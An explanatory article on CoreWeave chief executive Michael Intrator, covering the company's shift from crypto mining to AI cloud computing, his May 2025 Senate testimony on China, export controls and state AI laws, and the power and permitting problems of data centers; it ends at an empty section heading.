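# Michael Intrator of CoreWeave on AI computing infrastructure and competition with China

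## Michael Intrator and CoreWeave's move from crypto mining to AI computing

Michael Intrator is the co-founder and chief executive of CoreWeave, a New Jersey company that rents out large clusters of AI chips to firms such as Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. He is also its president and board chair, and signed its *Proxy Statement for 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026) under those titles. Building frontier AI models now takes enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity. CoreWeave supplies both, so Intrator often speaks about how quickly the United States can build data centers and whether it can stay ahead of China. He testified on those subjects at a Senate hearing in May 2025. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025) is the full record of that hearing.

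### A career in energy and pollution permits

Intrator's early career was in investing, not computing. According to CoreWeave's *Prospectus*, the disclosure document for its March 2025 stock-market listing, he worked at Natsource Asset Management, an investment and advisory firm, from September 1998 to July 2014, and rose to principal portfolio manager. He oversaw investments in environmental markets, where companies trade assets such as the right to emit a ton of carbon dioxide, and in related energy products. In January 2013, while still at Natsource, he co-founded Hudson Ridge Asset Management, a hedge fund that traded natural gas, and he ran it until January 2018. His degrees are in political science and public administration.

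A former colleague told CNBC that Natsource took part in the first over-the-counter trade under the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a cap-and-trade program for power plants in the northeastern United States. *Nvidia turned CoreWeave into a major player in AI* (NBC New York, 2025), which reports this account, describes Intrator and his colleague Brian Venturo as pioneers of carbon trading. Venturo followed Intrator to Hudson Ridge and then co-founded CoreWeave with him. The third founder, Brannin McBee, had traded for another commodity fund. Natsource's founder, Jack Cogen, joined CoreWeave's board in September 2017, the month the company was formed. It was then called The Atlantic Crypto Corporation and mined cryptocurrency.

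### Why one kind of chip could do three jobs

Crypto mining, film effects and AI all use the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which chipmakers first developed to draw the pictures in video games. A picture has millions of pixels, and a computer can calculate most of them independently. So a GPU contains thousands of small processing units that do the same arithmetic at the same time. An ordinary computer's central processor instead has a few powerful units, which suit varied tasks done one after another.

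Miners on Ethereum, the cryptocurrency network that Atlantic Crypto chose, competed by guessing numbers. A miner added a trial number to a batch of transactions, ran the result through a fixed scrambling function and checked whether the output fell below a target. The miner earned new coins if it did and tried another number if it didn't. Because no guess depended on any other, a chip that could make thousands at once won more often. Rendering visual effects means calculating how light falls on each pixel of each frame. Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying huge tables of numbers, which can be split into small multiplications and additions that run side by side. Runtime's *How CoreWeave went all-in on Nvidia to take on Big Cloud* reports that in 2007 the chipmaker Nvidia developed CUDA, a programming system that made it much easier to write programs for its GPUs.

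Venturo said on a podcast in 2020 that the founders picked Ethereum because it needed no specialized hardware, NBC New York reports. That choice mattered a great deal because an Ethereum miner whose business failed would still own general-purpose computing equipment, whereas Bitcoin miners had moved to chips that can only mine.

However, training a large model often requires different GPUs from those used for mining. A mining GPU can work alone with a slow connection, while training spreads one calculation over thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange results. This requires data-center chips with large memories and very fast networks between them.

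### What an AI cloud sells

A cloud company rents out computers that it owns or leases. The general clouds, mainly those of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, started out running websites, databases and office software, and they usually divide each machine among many customers. CoreWeave is an AI cloud, which rents out data centers built for AI work. According to the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, it typically rents a customer a whole cluster of GPUs for about four years. The customer pays 15% to 25% of the price up front and the rest monthly, and CoreWeave keeps the hardware running and guarantees that an agreed share of it will be available. Most of these contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays for the reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. CoreWeave also sells some computing on a pay-as-you-go basis.

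The engineering differs too. A website can lose a server without anyone noticing, but one failed component can slow or stop an entire training run. In its prospectus, CoreWeave estimates that a single cluster of 32,000 GPUs may need about 600 miles of fiber cable and 80,000 connections. It also says that AI work typically achieves 35% to 45% of a GPU's theoretical capacity and, based on internal testing, claims an improvement of up to about 20% on that kind of benchmark.

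Intrator prefers to explain the difference between CoreWeave and older clouds by comparing them to cars. He told Fortune (2024) that CoreWeave was the Maserati and the older clouds were the minivan, and by the 2025 listing he was comparing CoreWeave to a Lamborghini. The comparison is fair as a description of specialization, but it understates what the older clouds could do. Amazon had been renting out GPUs for a decade by then. Microsoft, which owns one of the largest general clouds, had become CoreWeave's biggest customer, but it came to CoreWeave when ChatGPT was straining its own data centers, so it was at least partly buying capacity that it did not have.

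### The pivot as Intrator tells it

Intrator described CoreWeave's origins in a 2021 post on the company's blog. In 2016 he and his colleagues bought a GPU, set it on a pool table in their lower Manhattan office and mined Ethereum with it for fun. The operation later moved to a garage in New Jersey. When coin prices collapsed in the "crypto-winter" of 2018 and 2019, the company bought equipment from distressed owners until it had tens of thousands of GPUs in seven facilities. Businesses that needed GPUs began contacting it, complaining that the big clouds offered little choice at "monopolistic prices". In 2019 the company bought Leonardo Render, a rendering service, and soon launched another of its own. Intrator wrote that the company had always chosen its chips for "optionality", so that they could earn money from mining at first and do other heavy computing later.

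CoreWeave's written statement to the Senate (2025) briefly summarized this history. The founders started with crypto in a garage, looked for other uses such as visual effects "and then AI", and in 2020 launched what Intrator called the world's first specialized cloud.

Independent accounts broadly support Intrator's. *How CoreWeave Went From Crypto Mining to Wall Street's A.I. Bellwether* (2025) differs on a minor detail, reporting that the founders ordered two GPUs from Amazon where Intrator remembers one. It also describes the purchases from distressed miners as a bet that the chips would eventually be used for AI. CoreWeave had customers outside crypto, too. The head of Molecule VFX, a New York effects studio, told CNBC that CoreWeave rendered its work faster than Amazon had, and set up equipment in Nevada in under a month when West Coast staff complained of delays. Venturo told Runtime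 that an early AI job came from an associate's friend, who needed computing power to run a text adventure game. He told Semafor that venture capitalists turned the founders down in 2019 when they tried to raise money for data centers designed around AI.

In Briefly's *CoreWeave's CEO says being 'nerdy' helped it pivot from crypto*, Intrator says that after the crypto winter the company "immediately started to look for other use cases". It may have, but those other uses brought in little revenue for three years. The Block's *CoreWeave previously mined Ethereum* (2025) reports that mining still brought in $9.7 million of the company's $15.8 million revenue in 2022, or 61%. Mining stopped that September, so that revenue came from only about nine months of mining. Venturo had explained that the company mined only on GPUs that no customer was using, which, if true, means that many of its GPUs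 had no customer during those months.

The notes to Castle Island's podcast episode *Brian Venturo (CoreWeave) on the journey from mining crypto to the cloud*, recorded before Ethereum ended mining, call the company the largest GPU miner in North America and credit it with 50,000 GPUs. At the end of 2022, CoreWeave counted a little over 17,000. The two counts may not cover the same things, but the likeliest explanation is that most of the mining cards never became part of the AI business. Intrator told the Senate that one GPU turned into hundreds, then thousands, then hundreds of thousands, but the company seems to have shed much of its first fleet and then built a different one.

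### What made the change possible

The crypto crash of 2018 and 2019 helped by making GPUs cheap and giving their owners a reason to look for other uses for them. Then in September 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, which ended the income from mining it. Because every Ethereum miner lost that income on the same day, the end of mining explains why CoreWeave had to change but does little to explain why it succeeded.

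CoreWeave's early AI customers brought in little money, and its revenue from everything other than mining was about $6 million in 2022. These customers mattered more for the experience and introductions they gave the company. According to Best of AI's summary of a TechCrunch interview, CoreWeave moved into AI training through a partnership with EleutherAI, a research group that built openly available language models, and that partnership led to business with Stability AI and OpenAI.

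OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after CoreWeave's mining ended. Demand strained Microsoft's data centers, and Microsoft began renting GPUs from CoreWeave. Microsoft supplied 35% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2023 and 62% in 2024. CoreWeave's total revenue rose from $16 million in 2022 to $229 million in 2023. Excluding mining, revenue rose nearly fortyfold.

CoreWeave could only take that business because it could get chips when almost nobody could get enough. Intrator had described an "early relationship" with Nvidia that quickly became strategic, and by 2021 Nvidia had given CoreWeave its top partner status for cloud computing. Runtime credits the partnership with securing GPUs for CoreWeave just as the crypto boom faded. Nvidia also had reasons to support CoreWeave. Its largest buyers were a handful of giant cloud companies, and CoreWeave notes in the prospectus that it helps diversify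 Nvidia's customer base. Nvidia also became an investor in CoreWeave and a customer.

In 2023 CoreWeave raised $2.3 billion in a loan led by the investment firms Blackstone and Magnetar, with its GPUs as collateral, at an effective interest rate above 14%. It borrowed over $7 billion more the next year at about 11%. CoreWeave already had a major customer and a supplier when it took out these loans, so they explain its size but not its entry into AI. I would not go as far as CNBC, which concluded that there would be no listed CoreWeave without Nvidia, but Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's shortage seem to be the two conditions it needed most.

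### How large it became

Intrator gave the Senate three snapshots of the company's growth, measured in GPUs and in megawatts (MW) of active power, meaning electric power that the data centers could already use. He labeled the earlier two "by 2023" and "by 2024", which a reader could easily take to mean the ends of those years. The prospectus dates the same figures to the last days of 2022 and 2023.

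| Date | Data centers | GPUs | Active power | Revenue that year | Net loss that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 ("by 2023") | 3 | over 17,000 | about 10 MW | $16 million | $31 million |
| End of 2023 ("by 2024") | 10 | over 53,000 | over 70 MW | $229 million | $594 million |
| End of 2024 | 32 | over 250,000 | about 360 MW | $1.9 billion | $863 million |

Intrator told the senators that this progress took "five short years", but nearly all of it happened in two. Power per GPU also rose, from roughly 0.6 kilowatts to about 1.4. The ratio is crude, since active power also covers cooling and spare capacity, but it is consistent with a company replacing its chips with ones that use much more power.

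CoreWeave listed on the Nasdaq on March 28, 2025. It had hoped to sell shares at $47 to $55, but investors balked, partly because they doubted the business model. The company cut the offering to $1.5 billion at $40 a share, and Nvidia stepped in as a buyer. The stock closed its first day at $40. After the listing, Intrator held about 37.5% of the shareholder votes, and the three founders together held almost 80%.

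By mid-2026, CoreWeave had 1.5 gigawatts (GW), or 1,500 MW, of active power, about four times the figure at the end of 2024, according to The Energy Mag (2026). Its contracted power, which includes power it has secured but cannot use yet, was about 3.7 GW. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $3.661 billion, nearly twice its revenue for the whole of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). It still lost $709 million that quarter, less than its net interest expense of $846 million. Its backlog, the revenue it has contracted but not yet earned, was about $132.5 billion, or some ten years of revenue at the 2026 rate. An analyst quoted in Dina's *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (2026) still calls the company "a structurally challenged business".

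### A trader's way of seeing computing

Intrator talks about computing power much as a gas trader talks about gas. At a conference in December 2025, he described the AI market as a "violent change in supply demand" and a "macro super-cycle", the commodity trader's term for a boom in demand that lasts many years. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Outsiders see a circular economy. CoreWeave's CEO sees a 'violent change'*, reports that he illustrated the shortage with a conversation he had with the head of a copper mining company. He blamed a "physical bottleneck" in getting the best chips to the companies that wanted them, and said it extended to the supply of raw metals.

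CoreWeave's approach resembled commodity trading in practice as well as in vocabulary. It bought GPUs from insolvent miners, as a commodity investor buys at the bottom of a cycle. It mined on idle GPUs, much as the owner of a gas plant sells into whichever market pays best that day. Venturo, another energy trader, described customers whose needs rise and fall quickly as "load-following", a term for power plants that adjust their output to demand.

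CoreWeave sells its computing capacity years ahead through take-or-pay contracts, which protects it against a fall in rental prices. These contracts have long been used in natural gas, where a buyer's promise to pay for a minimum volume lets the seller finance a field or a pipeline. CoreWeave uses them in much the same way, and Best of AI reports that it structures customer deals to cover the cost of its debt. It also secures electricity in advance. At the end of 2024 it had contracted for about 1.3 GW, more than three times what it could then use.

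The analogy to stored gas fails because GPUs become outdated as better chips are released. In his Senate statement, Intrator said Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips have four times the training performance of the Hopper generation from two years earlier. A four-year contract shifts much of the risk of obsolescence to the customer, for as long as the customer keeps paying. After that, CoreWeave plans to sign the older chips up to a new contract or rent them out on demand, at whatever the market price is by then.

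## The May 2025 Senate hearing: China, export controls and regulation

On May 8, 2025, six weeks after CoreWeave's stock-market listing, Intrator told the Senate Commerce Committee that the United States should want more computing power for years to come. CoreWeave's business depends on its customers wanting the same. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, opened the hearing by saying that America had to beat China in AI and that heavy regulation would get in the way.

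Intrator testified alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Microsoft was CoreWeave's largest customer, and OpenAI had agreed that March to buy nearly $12 billion of computing from CoreWeave. The four agreed on most things, and none of them argued for tighter export controls. But they were business partners with similar interests, so their agreement counts for less than agreement among four independent witnesses would.

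### Four requests

Intrator asked for four things, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's record. The first was stable policy for investors. Data centers take years to pay for themselves, so he wanted predictable rules and a dependable supply of parts. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, later asked him in writing how tariffs would affect his plans. He did not criticize the tariffs themselves, but replied that supply chain volatility could raise costs or cause delays, and that he hoped trade talks would bring clarity.

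Intrator also asked for more energy, faster permits and access to world markets. Finally, he asked for partnerships between government, companies and universities, including more training for data center workers. He gave the example of the New Jersey AI Hub, in which CoreWeave, Microsoft, Princeton University and the state's development authority together planned to invest over $72 million. In a written answer, he suggested that the government pool researchers' demand for computing, because CoreWeave gives priority to large contracts.

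All of these requests would lower CoreWeave's costs or widen its market. That is a reason to look closely at his argument that they serve the national interest, though it doesn't make the requests wrong.

### From computing power to national leadership

The fullest version of the argument is in CoreWeave's written statement. It has four steps:

1. AI models improve as developers use more computing power to train them.
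2. The main limit on AI progress is therefore access to large, efficient clusters of chips.
3. Countries that build these clusters first will attract AI development, and their advantage will compound.
4. The leading country will gain the most economically and militarily, and its values will shape the standards that govern AI everywhere.

Intrator described the relationship in the first step as "exponential". In his next sentence he wrote that it takes "orders of magnitude" more computing power to get "incremental gains" in performance. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so he was describing enormous increases in computing for small improvements. The cost of improvement grows exponentially, while performance itself grows slowly. Altman's statement for the same hearing had it the right way round. He wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly "the log of the resources used to train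 and run it". As a formula, with *I* for intelligence, *C* for computing power and *k* for a constant:

*I* ≈ *k* × log₁₀ *C*

Each time *C* grows tenfold, *I* rises by the same amount, *k*. Intrator wrote that the computing used to train the most advanced models had grown about 100,000 times between 2018 and 2025. That is five tenfold increases, so by Altman's formula it produced five equal steps of improvement, and a sixth would take ten times as much computing as the fifth. The 100,000 figure looks a little high, because Intrator cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training compute grows by a factor of four to five each year, which compounds to a factor of between 16,000 and 78,000 over seven years.

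By Altman's formula, a country with twice its rival's computing power would be only about a third of a step ahead, so a large lead in data centers would produce a much smaller lead in model quality.

The argument can be defended in two ways. Altman wrote that he believed the value of each added step of intelligence rises faster than exponentially, in which case even a small lead could be extremely valuable. Intrator did not make this claim. The stronger defense is that companies need computing power to run models as well as to train them, and twice as many chips can serve roughly twice as many users. Infrastructure therefore has a more direct effect on how widely a country can use AI than on how good its best model is.

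The later steps are weaker. Altman told the senators that AI needs computing power, algorithms and data, and that a country lacking any one of them can't make the best models. But Smith argued in his testimony that the countries that gained most from technologies such as electricity were the ones that adopted them fastest and most broadly, which weren't always the ones that invented them.

Smith also gave a counterexample to the idea that the leader writes the rules. The United States led the world in internet companies but never passed a national privacy law. Europe passed a privacy law, and most sizable American companies now follow European privacy rules at home because one system is simpler.

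Some of the companies Intrator cited as evidence of American strength were foreign. In a passage about powering "America's AI capabilities", he named IBM, Mistral and Cohere as leading companies that relied on CoreWeave. Mistral is French and Cohere is Canadian. Renting computers to allies may well serve American interests, but it also means that a country can develop AI on infrastructure that a foreign company owns.

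The witnesses tended to say that the race would depend on what their own companies did. Smith, whose company was building AI infrastructure in more than forty countries, said the biggest factor was whose technology the rest of the world adopted. Altman stressed popular products, and admitted that he was "talking my book a little bit". Intrator's case for infrastructure calls for caution for the same reason. A country short of computing power would probably fall behind, but he did not show that the country with the most would be able to set the terms for everyone else.

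### China and DeepSeek

Cruz asked each witness who was winning. Intrator, answering only for physical infrastructure and the software that runs it, said America was ahead but called its difficulty in building large projects its "Achilles heel". The other witnesses also said America was ahead, though not by much. Two senators estimated the lead in AI models at about six months or less. One of them, Eric Schmitt of Missouri, thought the lead in chips was closer to two years.

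Cruz then asked about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose app had briefly overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded AI tool earlier that year. Altman called it "not a huge deal", while Su and Smith placed it between a shock and a minor event. Intrator gave it more weight, calling it a "starting gun" that showed a much wider audience that China was a formidable competitor and that American victory was not guaranteed.

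He mentioned that the news had shaken financial markets but did not explain why. Investors sold shares in Nvidia and other AI suppliers in January 2025 because DeepSeek seemed to have built a strong model with far less computing power than they had thought necessary. This directly challenged Intrator's argument and his business. Su and Smith both addressed it, saying that people who face constraints find other ways to make progress.

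The usual reply is that people use more AI as it gets cheaper. Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold each year, and that lower prices lead to much more use. CoreWeave's experience has supported that reply so far, since its revenue has kept growing quickly since DeepSeek's release. However, the reply supports the argument about national leadership less well. If Chinese companies can stay close behind with fewer chips, demand for CoreWeave's data centers can grow rapidly without giving the United States a secure lead.

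Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked Intrator in writing to name the greatest security threat from China's use of AI. Intrator cited China's policy of civil-military fusion, under which civilian technology also serves the armed forces. He also cited China's effort to make its AI systems the foundation that other countries build on, which would give it more say over the rules for AI. He recommended expanding the American AI industry, limiting China's access to vital technology by "carefully calibrating" export controls, and supplying allies that commit to security standards.

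Schatz put the same question to Su and Smith. Su answered that AMD was in no position to rank national security threats. Smith worried about surveillance, cyber-espionage and disinformation, and recommended stronger cyber defenses and public exposure of Chinese attacks. Intrator's second threat is a real strategic concern, but it is also the threat most like a sales problem, and his solution included expanding his own industry.

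### The AI diffusion rule

The Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule in January 2025 to control where advanced AI chips went. It divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, could buy the chips with few limits, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained largely shut out. About 120 countries in the middle tier, Tier Two, faced caps on the number of GPUs they could import. Smith pointed out that this group included Switzerland, Poland, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. The rule also set security standards for data centers and covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

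One purpose of the rule was to stop China from getting chips through third countries. Critics objected that its caps gave friendly governments reason to think they couldn't count on American supplies. By the day of the hearing, President Trump had said he would rescind the rule, so Cruz asked the witnesses what, if anything, should replace it. The Commerce Department announced the rescission five days after the hearing.

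Intrator said that national security was "paramount". Beyond the limits that security required, he wanted regulators and companies to work out a framework together. He complained that the diffusion rule had not given companies enough opportunity to take part. In his written statement, he proposed that future controls should target specific and demonstrable threats, take account of the harm to American companies, and be coordinated with allies.

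Intrator made his main argument against broad controls in an exchange with Cantwell, recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). He said that countries want AI and that "nature abhors a vacuum", so if American companies don't supply it, buyers will accept something worse rather than go without. Cantwell suggested a "Tech NATO", in which the five most technologically advanced democracies would set common rules and tell others whom to buy from. Intrator called it an excellent objective but doubted that it would hold back demand in countries outside the group, which he said would "proceed with what they can proceed with."

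The four witnesses' answers to Cruz differed mainly in how much detail they gave:

| Witness | What to keep | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Some limits, with the biggest data centers, model training and core research in the United States | Help American AI spread, and build data centers for running models with partner countries |
| Su | Some restrictions for national security | Make the rules simple and stable, with wide access for allies |
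| Intrator | Whatever limits national security requires | Write the rest of the framework with industry |
| Smith | Security standards for data centers, safeguards against diversion, no access for China's military, and bans on uses such as building biological weapons | Drop the Tier Two caps and let trusted operators receive even the most advanced GPUs |

Only Smith gave an answer that an official could have started turning into a regulation. It would also have suited Microsoft, which has the staff and history to qualify as a trusted operator almost anywhere. Intrator's three tests are sensible but settle very little. Supporters of the diffusion rule could have accepted all three and still defended its caps, because he didn't say which chips, countries or quantities should face limits.

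CoreWeave's interest in export controls was mixed. Controls could limit its expansion abroad, and they reduced Nvidia's sales. Nvidia is CoreWeave's main supplier and one of its investors. But as a chip buyer, CoreWeave could also benefit, because during a shortage, GPUs that Nvidia can't sell overseas might go to American cloud companies.

### The case for tighter controls

The best argument for tight controls starts from Intrator's own premise that computing power is the main limit on AI progress. If he is right, restricting China's supply of chips is one of the most effective ways for the United States to stay ahead. Chips were also where the American lead was longest, if Schmitt's estimate was right. The reason to cap sales to third countries as well is that controls on China alone are easy to evade, since a Chinese company can buy chips through an intermediary or rent them in a data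 center abroad.

The vacuum argument also holds only if another supplier can fill the vacuum. Smith testified that China had begun offering developing countries subsidized access to chips, but he also said those chips were scarce. If China can't make enough for its own companies, it can't supply many other countries without slowing its own progress.

Smith supported the other side with the history of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Western companies set the early standards for mobile networks, then lost much of the market in developing countries to Huawei, whose equipment the Chinese government subsidized. Countries that had built their networks around Huawei found it hard to switch, which is a good reason to care about who supplies a country first. But on Smith's account, Huawei won through investment and subsidies, not because the US government had stopped anyone from buying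 American equipment. The example shows that Chinese suppliers can win on price, and they might do the same in AI even without export controls.

The better argument against tight controls is that caps punish many countries for the conduct of a few buyers. India and Poland have legitimate uses for far more chips than anyone is likely to smuggle through them, and inspections could catch diversion with less loss of goodwill. This favors something like Smith's proposal over both the diffusion rule and open sales, but only if the inspections work, and Intrator didn't discuss how they would.

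The vacuum argument also applies much better to Malaysia or India than to China. Cruz noted that Nvidia wanted American chips everywhere, "even in China", whereas Smith's proposal included safeguards to keep advanced chips from being diverted there. Intrator did not address Nvidia's position at the hearing, but his written answer to Schatz favored limiting China's access. Policy later moved closer to Nvidia's view. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip though not its newest, to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds.

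### Standards and state laws

Cantwell also asked whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to set standards for AI. Altman said it wasn't necessary but could be helpful. Intrator said yes, explaining that standards give companies a "common vocabulary" that lets them move faster.

Intrator differed slightly here from Cruz, who warned that "standards" was often a code word for regulation. But in his written answers, Intrator praised NIST's voluntary cybersecurity guidelines and supported similar ones for AI infrastructure, preferably led by industry. When Cantwell asked which new standards he wanted, he named none. Altman and Smith both asked for better methods of testing what AI models can do.

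Intrator had firmer views on state laws. He told Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming that a company could make an enormous investment and then find it "trapped" in a state whose rules prevented its full use. In his written statement, he added that states might define the same AI activity differently, and that the cost of complying would fall hardest on newer companies such as CoreWeave. He also feared that each European country would have its own rules.

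A data center can't move, so the worry is reasonable in principle, but Intrator gave no example of it happening. Most state proposals on AI concern what developers and users do with models, and a data center in one state can serve customers in another. State rules on land, water and electricity are more likely to strand a data center, and a federal law on AI models would leave those rules in place.

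At the hearing, Cruz attacked California's SB 1047 as a plan for a "California DMV" for AI models. He said the bill had been "overwhelmingly defeated", but the legislature passed it and the governor vetoed it in 2024. The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters, such as CoreWeave, to identify customers using enough computing power to train the biggest models, and to be able to shut off those customers' computing. These requirements would have added work and legal risk for the company, though they would hardly have made a data center unusable.

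Cruz's last question was whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" in which states couldn't issue comprehensive AI regulation, or some other form of federal preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law. Altman wasn't sure what a learning period meant, but liked the idea of a single, light federal approach. Su wanted an "aligned" federal approach with thoughtful regulation. Intrator said he agreed with both. He therefore endorsed a single federal approach, but not clearly a ten-year ban on comprehensive state regulation, and he didn't say what the federal rules should require.

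That omission matters because a single national standard could be strict, weak or nearly empty. Two weeks later, the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium that July. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself.

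### What Intrator left out

Intrator said almost nothing about whether AI models are safe. When Schmitt asked him how to keep AI from policing speech in the name of fighting misinformation, Intrator talked about how hard it is to invest under Europe's many rules. When Schmitt pressed him about content, he said CoreWeave's role was "really kind of below that" and left the question to OpenAI and Microsoft. His written statement discusses AI's importance to weapons and intelligence, but not how anyone should test powerful models or what should happen if one proves dangerous.

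This is partly because the senators barely asked him. Cantwell's written questions to Altman and Smith included one about the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that tested advanced models, but her questions to Intrator did not. A company that rents out computers can also reasonably say that it doesn't decide what a chatbot tells people.

A cloud company has more influence over safety than over speech. It knows who its largest customers are and how much computing they use, and it can cut them off. Smith's proposal for export controls relied on this control, because data center operators would have to keep out the Chinese military and block certain dangerous uses. Intrator also wanted to supply countries that commit to security standards, which someone has to enforce inside the data center. He told the senators in detail why companies like his needed government help to build faster,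 but did not say what those companies should do to prevent the misuse of what they build.

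## Finding power and sites: permits, Core Scientific and Britain

At the hearing, Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina asked Intrator what it was like to contract for electricity. Intrator split the problem into "access to power" and "access to scale power", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's record. The first means getting a usable connection somewhere, and the second means getting hundreds of megawatts in one place, which the largest AI developers now want.

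CoreWeave's own numbers show how different these are. At the end of 2024 its 32 data centers used about 11 MW each on average. Its power use per GPU shows how much a large cluster would need:

360 MW ÷ 250,000 GPUs ≈ 1.44 kilowatts per GPU

100,000 more GPUs × 1.44 kilowatts = 144 MW

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would therefore need as much power as 13 of CoreWeave's average sites, and a training run is hard to split among that many. The 144 MW estimate is probably too low for newer chips, which draw more power. Brad Smith told the senators that one Microsoft site in Wisconsin would use roughly 400 MW, more than CoreWeave's whole fleet used at the end of 2024.

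Intrator expected the shortage to get worse as data centers used up the sites that already had power. Utilities build grids for the busiest hours of the year, and some places have capacity to spare. A closed factory or a crypto mine may already have a large connection. Data centers take those places first because they are the quickest to use. When they run out, somebody has to build new power plants and lines, which Intrator said would be "really challenging" under existing rules. That seems right, though the scarcity that makes CoreWeave's next site harder to find also raises the value of the power it had already secured.

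### From a site to a running cluster

A power contract is only the start. The main steps are:

1. **Power contract.** The company or its landlord finds a site and signs for electricity. The local utility may have none to offer for years.
2. **Interconnection.** Engineers study whether the grid can carry the new load, then build whatever lines and substations it needs. The study can take a long time, and it can end in a large bill for upgrades.
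3. **Permits.** The project may need zoning approval, air permits for backup generators and sometimes federal permits. Reviews can run one after another, and opponents can sue.
4. **Electrical equipment.** Transformers and switchgear, which control and distribute the power, have long waiting lists.
5. **Building.** Contractors need steel, concrete, cooling equipment and electricians. Smith estimated that the country would have to train half a million new electricians over ten years.
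6. **Chips and networking.** Technicians install the GPUs, connect them and test the cluster.

Some of these steps overlap, but a cluster can't run until all of them are finished. In mid-2026, about 2.2 GW of CoreWeave's contracted power was not yet active, so some of these steps were still unfinished.

### Permits

Senator Cynthia Lummis asked Intrator how permitting had slowed CoreWeave down, adding that "the more specific you can be the better". He said that discussions of permitting were "excruciating", both for building quickly and for building at large scale, and that the power plants and lines that supply a data center raised further problems. He offered to go into more detail with her directly, but didn't name a permit, an agency or a delayed project.

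Smith described a problem that a senator could act on. He said Microsoft's biggest permitting problem in the United States was the federal wetlands permit, which the Army Corps of Engineers administers. It often took 18 to 24 months, while state and local permits typically took six to nine. Smith also had far more experience to draw on, since Microsoft had 872 permit applications under way in more than 40 countries at his last count.

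CoreWeave's business model probably explains part of the difference. The company mostly rented space from data center developers, who dealt with many of the permits. It would also have encountered fewer wetlands because, according to Intrator's written answer to Senator Edward Markey, it often refitted existing buildings instead of developing open land.

His requests were also general. In CoreWeave's written statement, he asked for predictable timelines, shorter waits for feasibility studies and interconnection, more transmission lines, and a mix of power sources that could keep up with demand. He wanted faster permits "while maintaining appropriate oversight" and said affected communities should have a voice. Few people would object to these requests. He left Congress the harder task of deciding which reviews to shorten and whose objections should no longer stop a project.

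Washington has since moved in the direction he wanted. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centers that add more than 100 MW of demand, and to make federal land available for them. In January 2026 the Army Corps added data centers to the projects that can use one of its general wetlands permits, which avoids the long individual review. That permit covers only projects that destroy up to half an acre of wetland, so it solves Smith's problem only at some sites. In December 2025 the House passed the SPEED Act, which would narrow federal environmental reviews and give opponents less time to sue, but it still needed the Senate's approval.

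None of these measures increases a utility's spare capacity. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate transmission, to write rules for connecting users of more than 20 MW. States and utilities had mostly handled those connections until then. The rules may matter more to CoreWeave than the permitting changes, because a data center with every permit still needs a connection.

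### Energy sources and other people's bills

Senator Brian Schatz asked Intrator in writing whether he supported Trump's efforts to expand coal power for data centers. Intrator didn't say yes or no. He favored a mix of renewables, nuclear power and fossil fuels burned with the "most efficient, low emitting technologies".

His answers about on-site generation are hard to reconcile. He told Schatz that CoreWeave was in several data centers that used clean energy, had on-site renewables "and/or" bought renewable energy certificates. But when Markey asked whether CoreWeave used any on-site or colocated generation, he answered "No." He may have meant that CoreWeave owned none, or those data centers may only have bought certificates. A certificate lets a company claim renewable power that someone else generated, while its own building still draws on the ordinary grid.

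Markey also asked for a list of every site with backup diesel generators, including their number and type. Intrator confirmed that the data centers had them but gave no list, explaining that the generators belonged to CoreWeave's landlords. Ownership makes no difference to the exhaust that nearby residents breathe. Batteries cover only the first four to six minutes of a power cut, but he wrote that CoreWeave was looking into using more of them.

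Electricity bills are the bigger political problem. Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania cited a Washington Post report that demand from data centers could raise household bills by as much as 20%. Intrator wrote that CoreWeave would pay surcharges for at least one large expansion due later in 2025, to fund rate protection for local customers. He promised that the company would pay its "fair share" of the costs of meeting its demand.

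Whether that is enough depends on how a data center raises bills. It can do so in two ways:

- The utility builds new lines and substations, then spreads the cost over all its customers. A surcharge on the data center can prevent this.
- The data center adds demand faster than anyone adds supply, so the market price of power rises for everyone. A surcharge for new lines does nothing about this.

The second effect can be very large. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. The price in its main auction rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $329 for 2026–27, and PJM's independent market monitor blamed data centers for much of the increase. Smith's promise to Fetterman was stronger than Intrator's because it covered both effects. Microsoft would pay for grid improvements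 and add as much new electricity to the grid as it used.

Local opposition now limits data center construction. Data Center Watch, which tracks it, counted $98 billion of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. In March 2026 large technology companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a White House pledge to pay for the new power and grid upgrades that their data centers need. The pledge is weaker than a utility tariff, which a regulator can enforce, but it shows that the industry now sees electricity bills as a threat to its plans. Intrator talked about permits mainly as a matter of slow procedure, but some of the delay comes from people who oppose a project and have learned how to stop it.

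### The bid for Core Scientific

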